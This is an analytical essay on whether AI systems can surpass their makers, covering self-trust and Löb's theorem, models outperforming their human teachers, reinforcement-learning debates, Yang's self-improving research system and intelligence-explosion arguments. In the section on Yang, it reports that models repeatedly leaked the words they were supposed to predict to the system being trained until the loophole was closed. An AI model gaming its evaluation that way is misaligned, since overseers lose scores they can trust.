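If a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, it is true," then it can prove the statement itself. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), this means a system can prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. If *T* could do this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including "this action is safe" for disastrous actions.

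The machine can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, if *T* can prove that the weaker system is reliable. That successor can then approve one that uses a still weaker system. As in Alexander's chains, each generation loses something so that its maker can vouch for it. Each machine must act on proofs from a weaker system than its maker's, but it could still be faster or better informed.

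*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers avoiding the problem by allowing the successor to think but not to act. The first machine then only has to judge particular conclusions, not endorse in advance everything the successor might do. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from change. The restriction makes the successor easier to trust but gives up some of the benefit of its greater strength, because its maker still has to approve what it does.

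Another way is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, the method assigns it at least 95% now, even if its probability without that information is low. The exception is paradoxical statements about the method's own future probabilities, on which it can expect to do better now than later. This is a kind of trust in a better-informed successor, but the successor is a later stage of the same method, not a new design. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly finds it plausible that a reasoner could trust itself if it made revisable estimates, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such a reasoner.

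Löb's theorem also causes problems for theories of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow agents to reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this. A consistent logic can describe such agents, but a maker still has to find out whether a particular successor deserves trust.

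A maker cannot predict everything a cleverer successor will do, because that would require being as clever as the successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as the problem of trusting a smarter future self without being able to predict it. The results it describes cover only limited kinds of decision procedure.

Amin's approach is to prove one specific property of each change. In her main example, a program can change the rules it runs by only if it supplies a proof that the new rules preserve the behaviour of the old ones. She starts with a programming language in which applying a number to other numbers has no meaning. A checker accepts a change that makes this multiplication, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 remains 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would then be 6.

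The program that proposes these changes can be much cleverer than the checker, and nobody has to know that it is truthful. But the checker establishes only that the old behaviour is preserved, so it would accept a useless addition with a valid proof.

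## Language models trained on human work

A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote. In *pretraining*, its developers train it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of one, in a very large collection of writing. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. So it might seem that the model can at best do as well as the people it imitates.

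*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title word as a model doing better than every person whose work it learned from. Whether a model can do this depends partly on what it has to beat.

### Passing one person, or everyone

Suppose 100 people take a test with 100 questions. The average score is 50 and the best is 75, but at least one person answers each of 98 questions correctly. A model trained on their answers outscores the average contributor if it gets 60 and the best individual if it gets 80. To outscore the whole community, it would have to answer one of the two questions that nobody got right.

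People often confuse these levels. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Hardly anyone can do that, so the chatbot has broader knowledge than most people. But it may know less about each subject than specialists do.

### Four ways past a teacher

One way is to average out errors. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven judges, it is right about 92% of the time. But if the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

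When there are many possible answers, voting can work even if each teacher is usually wrong. Abreu and colleagues invented facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them, and simulated experts who wrote about them. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts. GPT-2, a small language model trained on their writing, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

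A model can also combine what different people know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% over both. If they write equally often in each field, a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers is also right 60% of the time. But people tend to write about what they know. If the expert in each field supplies 90% of the writing on it, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, well above either author's 60%. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on two experts can gain in this way only if each expert tends to write more on topics where they are the more accurate of the two.

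Combining facts from different authors can also produce answers that nobody gave. If one author mentions the town where a poet was born and another mentions which country the town is in, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the poet's native country, though neither author could.

A third way is to generate many attempts and check them. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 100, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one proof, and a program such as Lean can identify it. This is Ashby's selection again, but the model produces much better candidates than chance would. The method requires a reliable check.

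Finally, a model can learn from outcomes. Its developers give it problems, check the results, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned in a similar way by playing against itself.

These methods differ in how far they can take a model beyond its teachers. Averaging can only produce an answer that at least one teacher gave. Combining can produce a new answer, but it still follows from things that people had written down. Searching and learning from outcomes add information that did not come from the teachers, namely whether an attempt worked, so they are the most likely ways for a model to surpass the whole community.

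### Chess learned from ordinary players

Zhang and colleagues tested averaging with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three small language models to predict the next characters in written records of games. The first model learned only from games between players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The researchers didn't give the models the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

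A model's choice of move depends on a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts its teachers would play it. Near 0, it always picks the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that in some position 60% of players find the right move and the rest make various blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model blunders 40% of the time, like a typical player. Near 0, it always plays the right move, because most players do. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1 if all the teachers are equally likely to be the source in every situation.

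The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at around 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95%, so the model trained on players below 1,000 was far stronger than they were. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions where a typical player might have made a mistake that lost the game.

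The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in this way. Consistent with this explanation, moves in common positions varied less in the stronger group. If they are right, averaging can raise a model only to the level its teachers would reach without their individual lapses. The researchers stress that they found no evidence of new solutions that a human expert could not devise.

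### Weak teachers and strong students

Samuel was a weak teacher for his program. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much a teacher's weakness holds a student back by having small models teach large ones. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it answer new questions, and then trained a large model on those answers, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do.

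They measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75, and the large model trained on correct answers 90, the student has closed half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60 and close none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years earlier, typically closed about half the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It closed nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, and no single method worked well on every task.

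So a student can outperform its teacher even when the teacher supplies every answer it trains on. But the student in this experiment was a large model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues describe the weak teacher as drawing out abilities the student already had rather than teaching it anything new. They warn that this may have been artificially easy, since the student's earlier training included text by people who do such tasks well. A human teaching a model to do something no human can do would not have that help. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can surpass everyone it has learned from.

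Later theory supports both halves of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one kind of prediction task and under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. The paper also finds that a poor teacher limits the student, and that too much training on the teacher's answers makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

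### Models that learn from models

If a model could surpass its teachers just by imitating them, each model might be able to teach a better one. Shumailov and colleagues tried something like this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model with 125 million adjustable numbers on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated this for several generations.

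The models got worse over the generations. Their *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. The damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round.

When each language model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare information disappears first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model is trained on 1,000 documents from its predecessor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease. Each model also introduces new errors, and nothing in the process distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

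This is close to the loss Proclus expected at every step of production. But whether there is a loss depends on the training procedure. AlphaZero learned only from its own games and kept improving, because the rules of chess determined who won each one.

### Does reinforcement learning add capacity?

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on learning from outcomes to make language models better at mathematics and programming. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it got from pretraining more often.

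Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a base model can solve 80 problems out of 100, but succeeds in only a tenth of its attempts at each. It solves about 8 on the first try and nearly all 80 within 256 tries. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it can solve only 60 problems, but succeeds in 70% of its attempts at them. It now solves about 42 on the first try, but never more than 60 however many tries it gets.

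Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the base models solved more when allowed many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion adjustable numbers solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-try accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. The researchers read some of the base models' rare successes to check for lucky guesses, and nearly all contained at least one valid line of reasoning.

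They also found that learning from a stronger model's written reasoning did widen the range of problems a model could solve. This helps less when the goal is to surpass the strongest teacher available.

A month later, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. They reported that it could then solve some problems, especially logic puzzles, that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The model improved most on the kinds of problems the base model had handled worst.

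Several papers from 2026 find that reinforcement learning enables a model to solve some new problems but makes it unable to solve others it could solve before. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard reinforcement learning made 5.4% of problems newly solvable, but the model could no longer solve 6.3% that the base model could. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems became solvable while a larger number became unsolvable as training went on, so the total concealed the gain.

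Some of these changes are probably due to luck. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so if it succeeds on a second test, it may seem to have learned something. But luck does not easily explain another result in the same paper. After training on only the problems that were hardest for the base model, the trained model solved a larger share of problems on difficult tests in 256 attempts than the base model did.

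The losses occur because training usually has no success to reinforce on problems the base model rarely solves, while changes made for other problems may wipe out the model's rare successes. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of eight will contain a correct answer only about 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that such problems are the fragile ones and proposes leaving the model's behaviour on them unchanged.

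The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning directly after pretraining improved both a model's first attempts and the range of questions it could solve given many attempts. When the model first studied correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its first attempts.

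Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, side with Yue, but their figures only partly support that view. During training, the share of school mathematics problems that a small model solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which is fair for the 94.5%. But the unsolved share fell by over 40%, and on Yue's account it should not have fallen at all. Their better evidence is that they could detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity about equally well throughout training, so training had apparently not made its internal representation of mistakes any clearer.

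The two sides disagree partly over the meaning of "capacity". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they count only what a model can do in a realistic number. By that standard, making old skills more reliable can create a new capacity. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument about long chains of reasoning, where the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a proof has 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% a step, it succeeds about once in 13, so a proof that was practically out of reach becomes feasible without the model learning any new kind of step.

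I think this is the most sensible way to describe the results. A student who hands in 256 answers, only one of them right, and can't say which one it is doesn't know how to solve the problem. So even pure sharpening can take a model past a human who was ahead of it. Experiments with small models on problems that people have already solved can't settle whether it can take a model past all human knowledge.

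### Yang's self-improving systems

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) starts from the claim that human creators limit current AI systems in three ways: the systems learn inefficiently from small collections of text, they run out of human writing to learn from, and they depend on learning methods that people invented. He defines a continually self-improving AI as one that, once created, can improve itself better than its human creators can. This definition covers only the ability to improve the AI, so a system could meet it and still be worse than people at everything else.

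To stretch a fixed supply of human text, Yang trained a model to write one document given a related one, used it to generate many new documents, and then trained a second model from scratch on the real and generated text together. For comparison, Yang trained another model on 20 times as much real text. The generated documents provided about 43% of the benefit of the extra real text for a model with 3 billion parameters and 58% for one with 6 billion.

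Shumailov's models got worse when trained on generated text, but Yang kept the real documents alongside the generated ones, and his generator learned connections between documents that ordinary pretraining ignores. In the largest experiment, 6.5% of the generated documents still contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. Yang says the method adds no information beyond what was already in the collection, which makes it a useful test of the idea that a creation cannot produce more than its makers put into it. Even if that idea is true of information, a system can become more capable by making better use of the information it has.

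For the third limit, Yang had language models do research on how to train language models. The models proposed ideas in plain English and turned them into code, and an automated system ran the experiments and reported the scores. Each later round included both new combinations of ideas that had worked and ideas meant to be unlike any before. One task was to improve a small model's accuracy at mathematics within a fixed training time, and the other was to train a small language model to a given standard as fast as possible.

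| | Accuracy at mathematics | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Code supplied at the start | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | under 2.1 minutes |

On the mathematics task, the search beat the best student in a Stanford graduate course, who had worked on the same assignment, by only 0.6 points. It is safer to call this a tie. Even on a test with 5,000 questions, a score near 69% would have a standard error of about 0.65 points from chance alone, and the search had picked its winner from several hundred ideas by their scores on the same problems.

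The winning idea was also modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, found that a simpler training rule worked better than the standard one, and reached 69.4% by carefully tuning numerical settings. The model's best idea that required a real change to the method reached 67.4%.

People were far ahead on the speed task. The search made training 1.8 times as fast as the original code, while the human record made it about 17 times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair, because the search was trying to get the best model in 25 minutes, not to reach the standard sooner. It also compares a short search with a public leaderboard on which many people have built on one another's work, which makes it a comparison between an individual and a community. Yang's system fell far short of the community's record, although it matched the best result from a class.

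Only one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, kept finding better ideas as the search continued, while the other two levelled off early. Yang also tried reinforcement learning on the ideas themselves, which improved the average idea but not the best. During development, models repeatedly found ways to give the system they were training access to the words it was supposed to predict, until he closed the loophole. Because a search finds whatever scores well, its maker has to be sure that the score measures what she wants.

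Yang is measured about these results, writing that "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity" and that this meets his definition only by brute force. He seems to undervalue quantity a little, since natural selection relied on it alone. But he is right that trying more things than a person has time for is different from having better judgement.

### Einstein's equations

Yang ends by asking whether a creation could surpass its creator in a deeper way, and answers that Einstein's equations of gravity, in a precise sense, "knew more than Einstein did". Einstein published them in 1915. When he applied them to the whole universe two years later, he found that a universe containing matter could not stay still. Astronomers then believed the universe was static, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to allow a static solution. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies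 are moving away from us, which was evidence that the universe is not static.

The mathematics is easy to follow in the simplest case, a universe whose space is flat. Let *a* be the scale of distances, *ȧ* the rate at which it changes, *ρ* the density of matter and *G* the constant of gravitation. Then

(*ȧ*/*a*)² = 8π*Gρ*/3

If there is any matter, the right side is greater than zero, so *ȧ* cannot be zero and the universe must be changing size.

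But the equation fixes only the square of *ȧ*, so it is equally compatible with a shrinking universe. The original equations implied that the universe was not static, and Hubble's observations were needed to show that it was expanding. The added term was not simply a mistake, either. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, whereas the unmodified equations, with ordinary matter alone, imply that it should be slowing down. Cosmologists now usually explain the acceleration with a cosmological constant, although not with the value Einstein chose.

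A bigger difficulty is that equations do not derive their own consequences. Einstein's equations had consequences he disliked, but people derived them, including Alexander Friedmann, who in 1922 published solutions describing an expanding universe. This is again Turing's point against Lovelace, that people do not see every consequence of what they state. Euclid did not know every theorem that follows from his axioms, but that does not make the axioms more intelligent than he was.

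The story is also one success chosen in hindsight. Plenty of theories have contradicted their authors' beliefs and been wrong. Yang calls the analogy "suggestive, not rigorous", and it correctly suggests that a maker's beliefs don't limit what the thing made can contain. A language model is a better candidate than a theory for surpassing its maker, because it can derive consequences rather than merely have them. If a model discovered something no person knew, that would count as evidence.

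### Known answers and open questions

A test with known answers cannot show that a model has discovered something new. One such test is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to be research-level.

Few mathematicians, if any, could solve all of the Tier 4 problems, which come from many different fields. A model that did so would very probably have surpassed every individual mathematician, but not mathematicians as a group, because marking its work requires somebody who already knows the answers.

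Open problems are a fairer test of whether a model has surpassed the mathematical community. A proof that Lean accepts is hard to dispute, provided it proves the statement mathematicians care about. If a model proves a new result, it has gone beyond all the human work it was trained on, at least on that question.

Open-ended research is harder to judge because it has no equivalent of Lean. Yang describes earlier studies in which language models' research ideas often looked convincing to expert reviewers but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. His own system evaluated ideas by running them, which is a better check, but he did not test whether the most successful ones would also work on larger models or other data.

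Some of the system's ideas closely resembled papers that had come out within three months of when Yang was writing, although the models could not look anything up. This suggests that the models can produce the kind of idea researchers are currently working on. But Yang did not assess how new the ideas were, and he writes that the search does not yet produce fundamentally new methods.

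## Machines that design better machines: Good, Chalmers and the proposed ceilings

Yang's language models searched for better ways to train language models, but people built the search system. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, considered what would happen once machines could also build such systems better than people.

### The last invention

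Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

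A machine might be a better designer than people only because it is quicker, and reach in a week the same design that took its makers ten years. This leaves a gap in the argument, which relies on the assumption that a better designer can make something better than people could have made. Since people made the machine, such a design would also be better than the machine itself.

Good thought that people would probably build the first such machine in man's "own image", but he declined to guess what principles later machines would work on. So even if the first machine shares our limits, his argument doesn't imply that its successors will.

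### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
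3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the next two. He also makes an exception for *defeaters*, things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck. To avoid disputes about consciousness, he measures intelligence purely by behaviour.

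Premise 2 depends on an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Having children is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving them would not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. If he is right, the methods that most reliably produce an intelligence equal to its creator are poor ways to produce a greater one.

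For premise 3, Chalmers imagines a chain in which each machine creates the next. The chain keeps going if a machine that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can also create something significantly more intelligent than its maker could. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. (Alexander's theorem rules out an endless chain only if each machine knows its successor's code and truthfulness, which Chalmers does not assume.)

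The thesis only has to hold for long enough to reach AI++. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 20% more intelligent than the last, that takes 26 generations.

Chalmers also shows that the argument can work without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It requires one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create systems that program better still. It also requires that the capacities people care about increase along with the self-amplifying one.

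### A chain of gains

Put people at 100 and suppose that they build a machine at 120, which builds a better machine, and so on. If each gain is *q* times the last, the level after *n* generations is

100 + 20(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹)

| Each gain, compared with the last | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 120 | 130 | 135 | 138.8 | 139.96 | 140.00 |
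| 0.9 times as large | 120 | 138 | 154 | 182 | 230 | 276 |
| Equal | 120 | 140 | 160 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 1.2 times as large | 120 | 144 | 173 | 249 | 619 | 3,834 |

When *q* is less than 1, the level never passes 100 + 20/(1 − *q*). This limit is 140 if each gain is half the last, and 300 if each is 0.9 times the last. Equal gains produce linear growth. The proportionality thesis corresponds to the bottom row, where every machine is 20% better than its maker.

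In every row, each machine surpasses its maker, and all of them surpass people. Someone who expects gains to halve can therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept that a creation can surpass its creator. The disagreement about explosions is over how intelligent successive machines will become.

How long a ratio lasts matters as much as its size. If gains grow by a factor of 1.2 for ten generations and then start to halve, the chain levels off at about 722, which is finite but far above 140. Early results would again be little help, because the four rows differ by at most 14 points after two generations.

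Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. He replies that the measure has to match ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. This seems fair for comparing a human with a mouse, but those judgements are little help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 20% more intelligent than another.

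### Chalmers's obstacles

Chalmers divides the ways an explosion might fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle is one that would prevent a capacity from amplifying itself. One such obstacle would be that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. Another would be that humans are too limited to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He answers that our ability to program and to emulate physical systems suggests otherwise.

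Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together these increases would come to only about 21%. He nevertheless finds proportionality plausible, because small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

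The comparison is weak evidence. Turing also had an unusual education and other mathematicians' work to build on, so his results don't measure the effect of intelligence alone. Even if a little more intelligence made a great difference in 1936, it might make less difference to a machine that has already found the easier improvements.

Correlation obstacles arise when the capacity that amplifies itself has little effect on other capacities. Machines might become better and better at programming without becoming better at science or at making peace. Chalmers leaves open how strongly such capacities are correlated, but suspects that the correlations are strong enough to make an explosion interesting.

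Chalmers calls manifestation obstacles "defeaters". Some depend on circumstances, such as disasters or a lack of energy, and he notes that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of resources. Others depend on motivation. People might forbid the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor is against its interests. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

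### When improvements get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that a long period of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim with thin evidence. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so the industry kept chips improving at the same rate only by hiring more researchers.

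This is evidence against a fixed research staff sustaining exponential progress. It is less clearly an objection to Good, because in his scenario the researchers improve too. The dispute is over whether machines can get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but that nobody thinks computers became that much more intelligent. It also cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

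But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. The finding supports the claim that hardware alone is an expensive way to improve more strongly than the claim that intelligence itself must level off.

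The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He pointed out that a system could improve itself infinitely often and still stay below some bound, as in the top row of the table. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy replied that diminishing returns don't necessarily imply a bound. The terms of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., keep shrinking, but their sum eventually exceeds any number.

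The mathematics is right, but a chain with no ceiling can still grow too slowly for an explosion and remain, for practical purposes, not far above its makers. If the gains in the chain are 20, 20/2, 20/3 and so on, the machines take 83 generations to reach 200 and more than 10²¹⁴ to reach 10,000, which is 100 times the human level. Even at one second per generation, reaching 10,000 would take far longer than the age of the universe.

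Walsh also objected that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and he considered this objection among his strongest. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess superbly but cannot improve its own design. Yampolskiy, who called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, replied that a system superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research. That answers Walsh if such a system exists, but it leaves open whether anyone can build one.

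### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's other main objection is that improving one part of a process may not help much if another part stays the same. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and 20 waiting for experiments. A machine that writes code ten times as fast cuts the project to 28 days. One that writes code instantly cuts it to 20, so faster coding alone can never make the project more than five times as fast.

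Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that a cleverer researcher also needs fewer experiments. That would raise the limit on speed above five, but it wouldn't remove the limit unless the waiting time also kept shrinking.

### Physics and problems that stay hard

Walsh also relied on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Some mathematical problems are *undecidable*, meaning no procedure solves every case. Others are solvable but quickly become impractical as they grow. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

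Yampolskiy answered that a machine doesn't need to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, because there are many solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good reply, since humans can't solve undecidable problems either. These limits apply to both maker and creation, so they don't prevent a creation from equaling its maker.

Physical limits set a very high ceiling. Signals travel along human nerves at up to about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times as fast. A brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit would let a machine erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on that power. The brain's synapses pass perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second, so even if each signal were equivalent to erasing a thousand bits, the limit would allow several thousand times as much computation on the same power.

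Engineers may never come close to these limits, and more computation does not guarantee more intelligence. But physics gives no reason to think the ceiling is near the human level.

### Faster or more intelligent

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. By our clocks, the first step takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, so infinitely many steps fit into four years.

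A University of Notre Dame lecture starts such a chain with a machine whose IQ is 150. Its successor, with an IQ of 165, arrives after two years, and the next, at about 182, arrives a year later. After ten steps, with less than a day and a half of the four years remaining, the IQ is only about 390, so nearly all of the explosion would have to happen in those last hours. The thirtieth step would last about 0.12 seconds, and no factory could make a faster chip in that time. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics prevent the process from continuing forever, but thinks it could still go far beyond human capacity.

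In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked what would count as an explosion. He imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the minds and their world sped up together, the inhabitants would notice nothing. Outsiders would see centuries of history pass in a year, and would soon be unable to follow events or take part in them. An explosion in speed would therefore be visible only from outside. For the inhabitants to see progress, their intelligence would have to increase.

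Walsh similarly argued that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster would presumably still not play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that IQ tests reward speed. His second point is better, because a faster creation has an advantage on any timed test, as Alexander granted.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

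The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be a higher kind of mind than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people *universal explainers*, able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. In his view, a machine might become one too, and it could have far more speed and memory than we do, but it could not understand anything that people are inherently unable to understand.

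On this view, if maker and creation are the same kind of mind, that supports the claim that they are equal. It also rules out one way the creation could surpass its maker, because no mind can explain more things than one that can already explain everything explicable.

Deutsch's model is the computer. In 1936, Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains why physicists expect this to hold for future machines too. Quantum computers can simulate any known physical process, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, although sometimes extremely slowly. So an intelligent machine could solve some problems faster than existing computers, but it apparently could not compute anything that they couldn't compute with unlimited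 time and memory.

The step from computers to minds is harder to justify. A home computer from 1985, with enough extra memory, could run any program, but it couldn't explain anything unless somebody wrote a program that explains. A patient clerk with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a superintelligent program and understand none of its conclusions. Deutsch therefore needs to show that human minds already have the right program, which doesn't follow from the universality of computers. He can point out that people have explained what stars are made of, knowledge that was no use to their ancestors on the savannah. But successes so far don't prove that people can explain everything that can be explained.

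Even if Deutsch is right, the difference in speed could be enormous. A mind working at a million times human speed would do more than 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. People could in principle follow its explanations, but they would die long before they caught up. Deutsch answers that people can use computers to increase their own speed and memory. If so, people would have to keep changing themselves to stay equal to their creations.

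### Does the loop sustain itself?

By 2026 researchers had begun to estimate the gain ratio for real AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) models AI research as two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms make new improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems help to find better algorithms.

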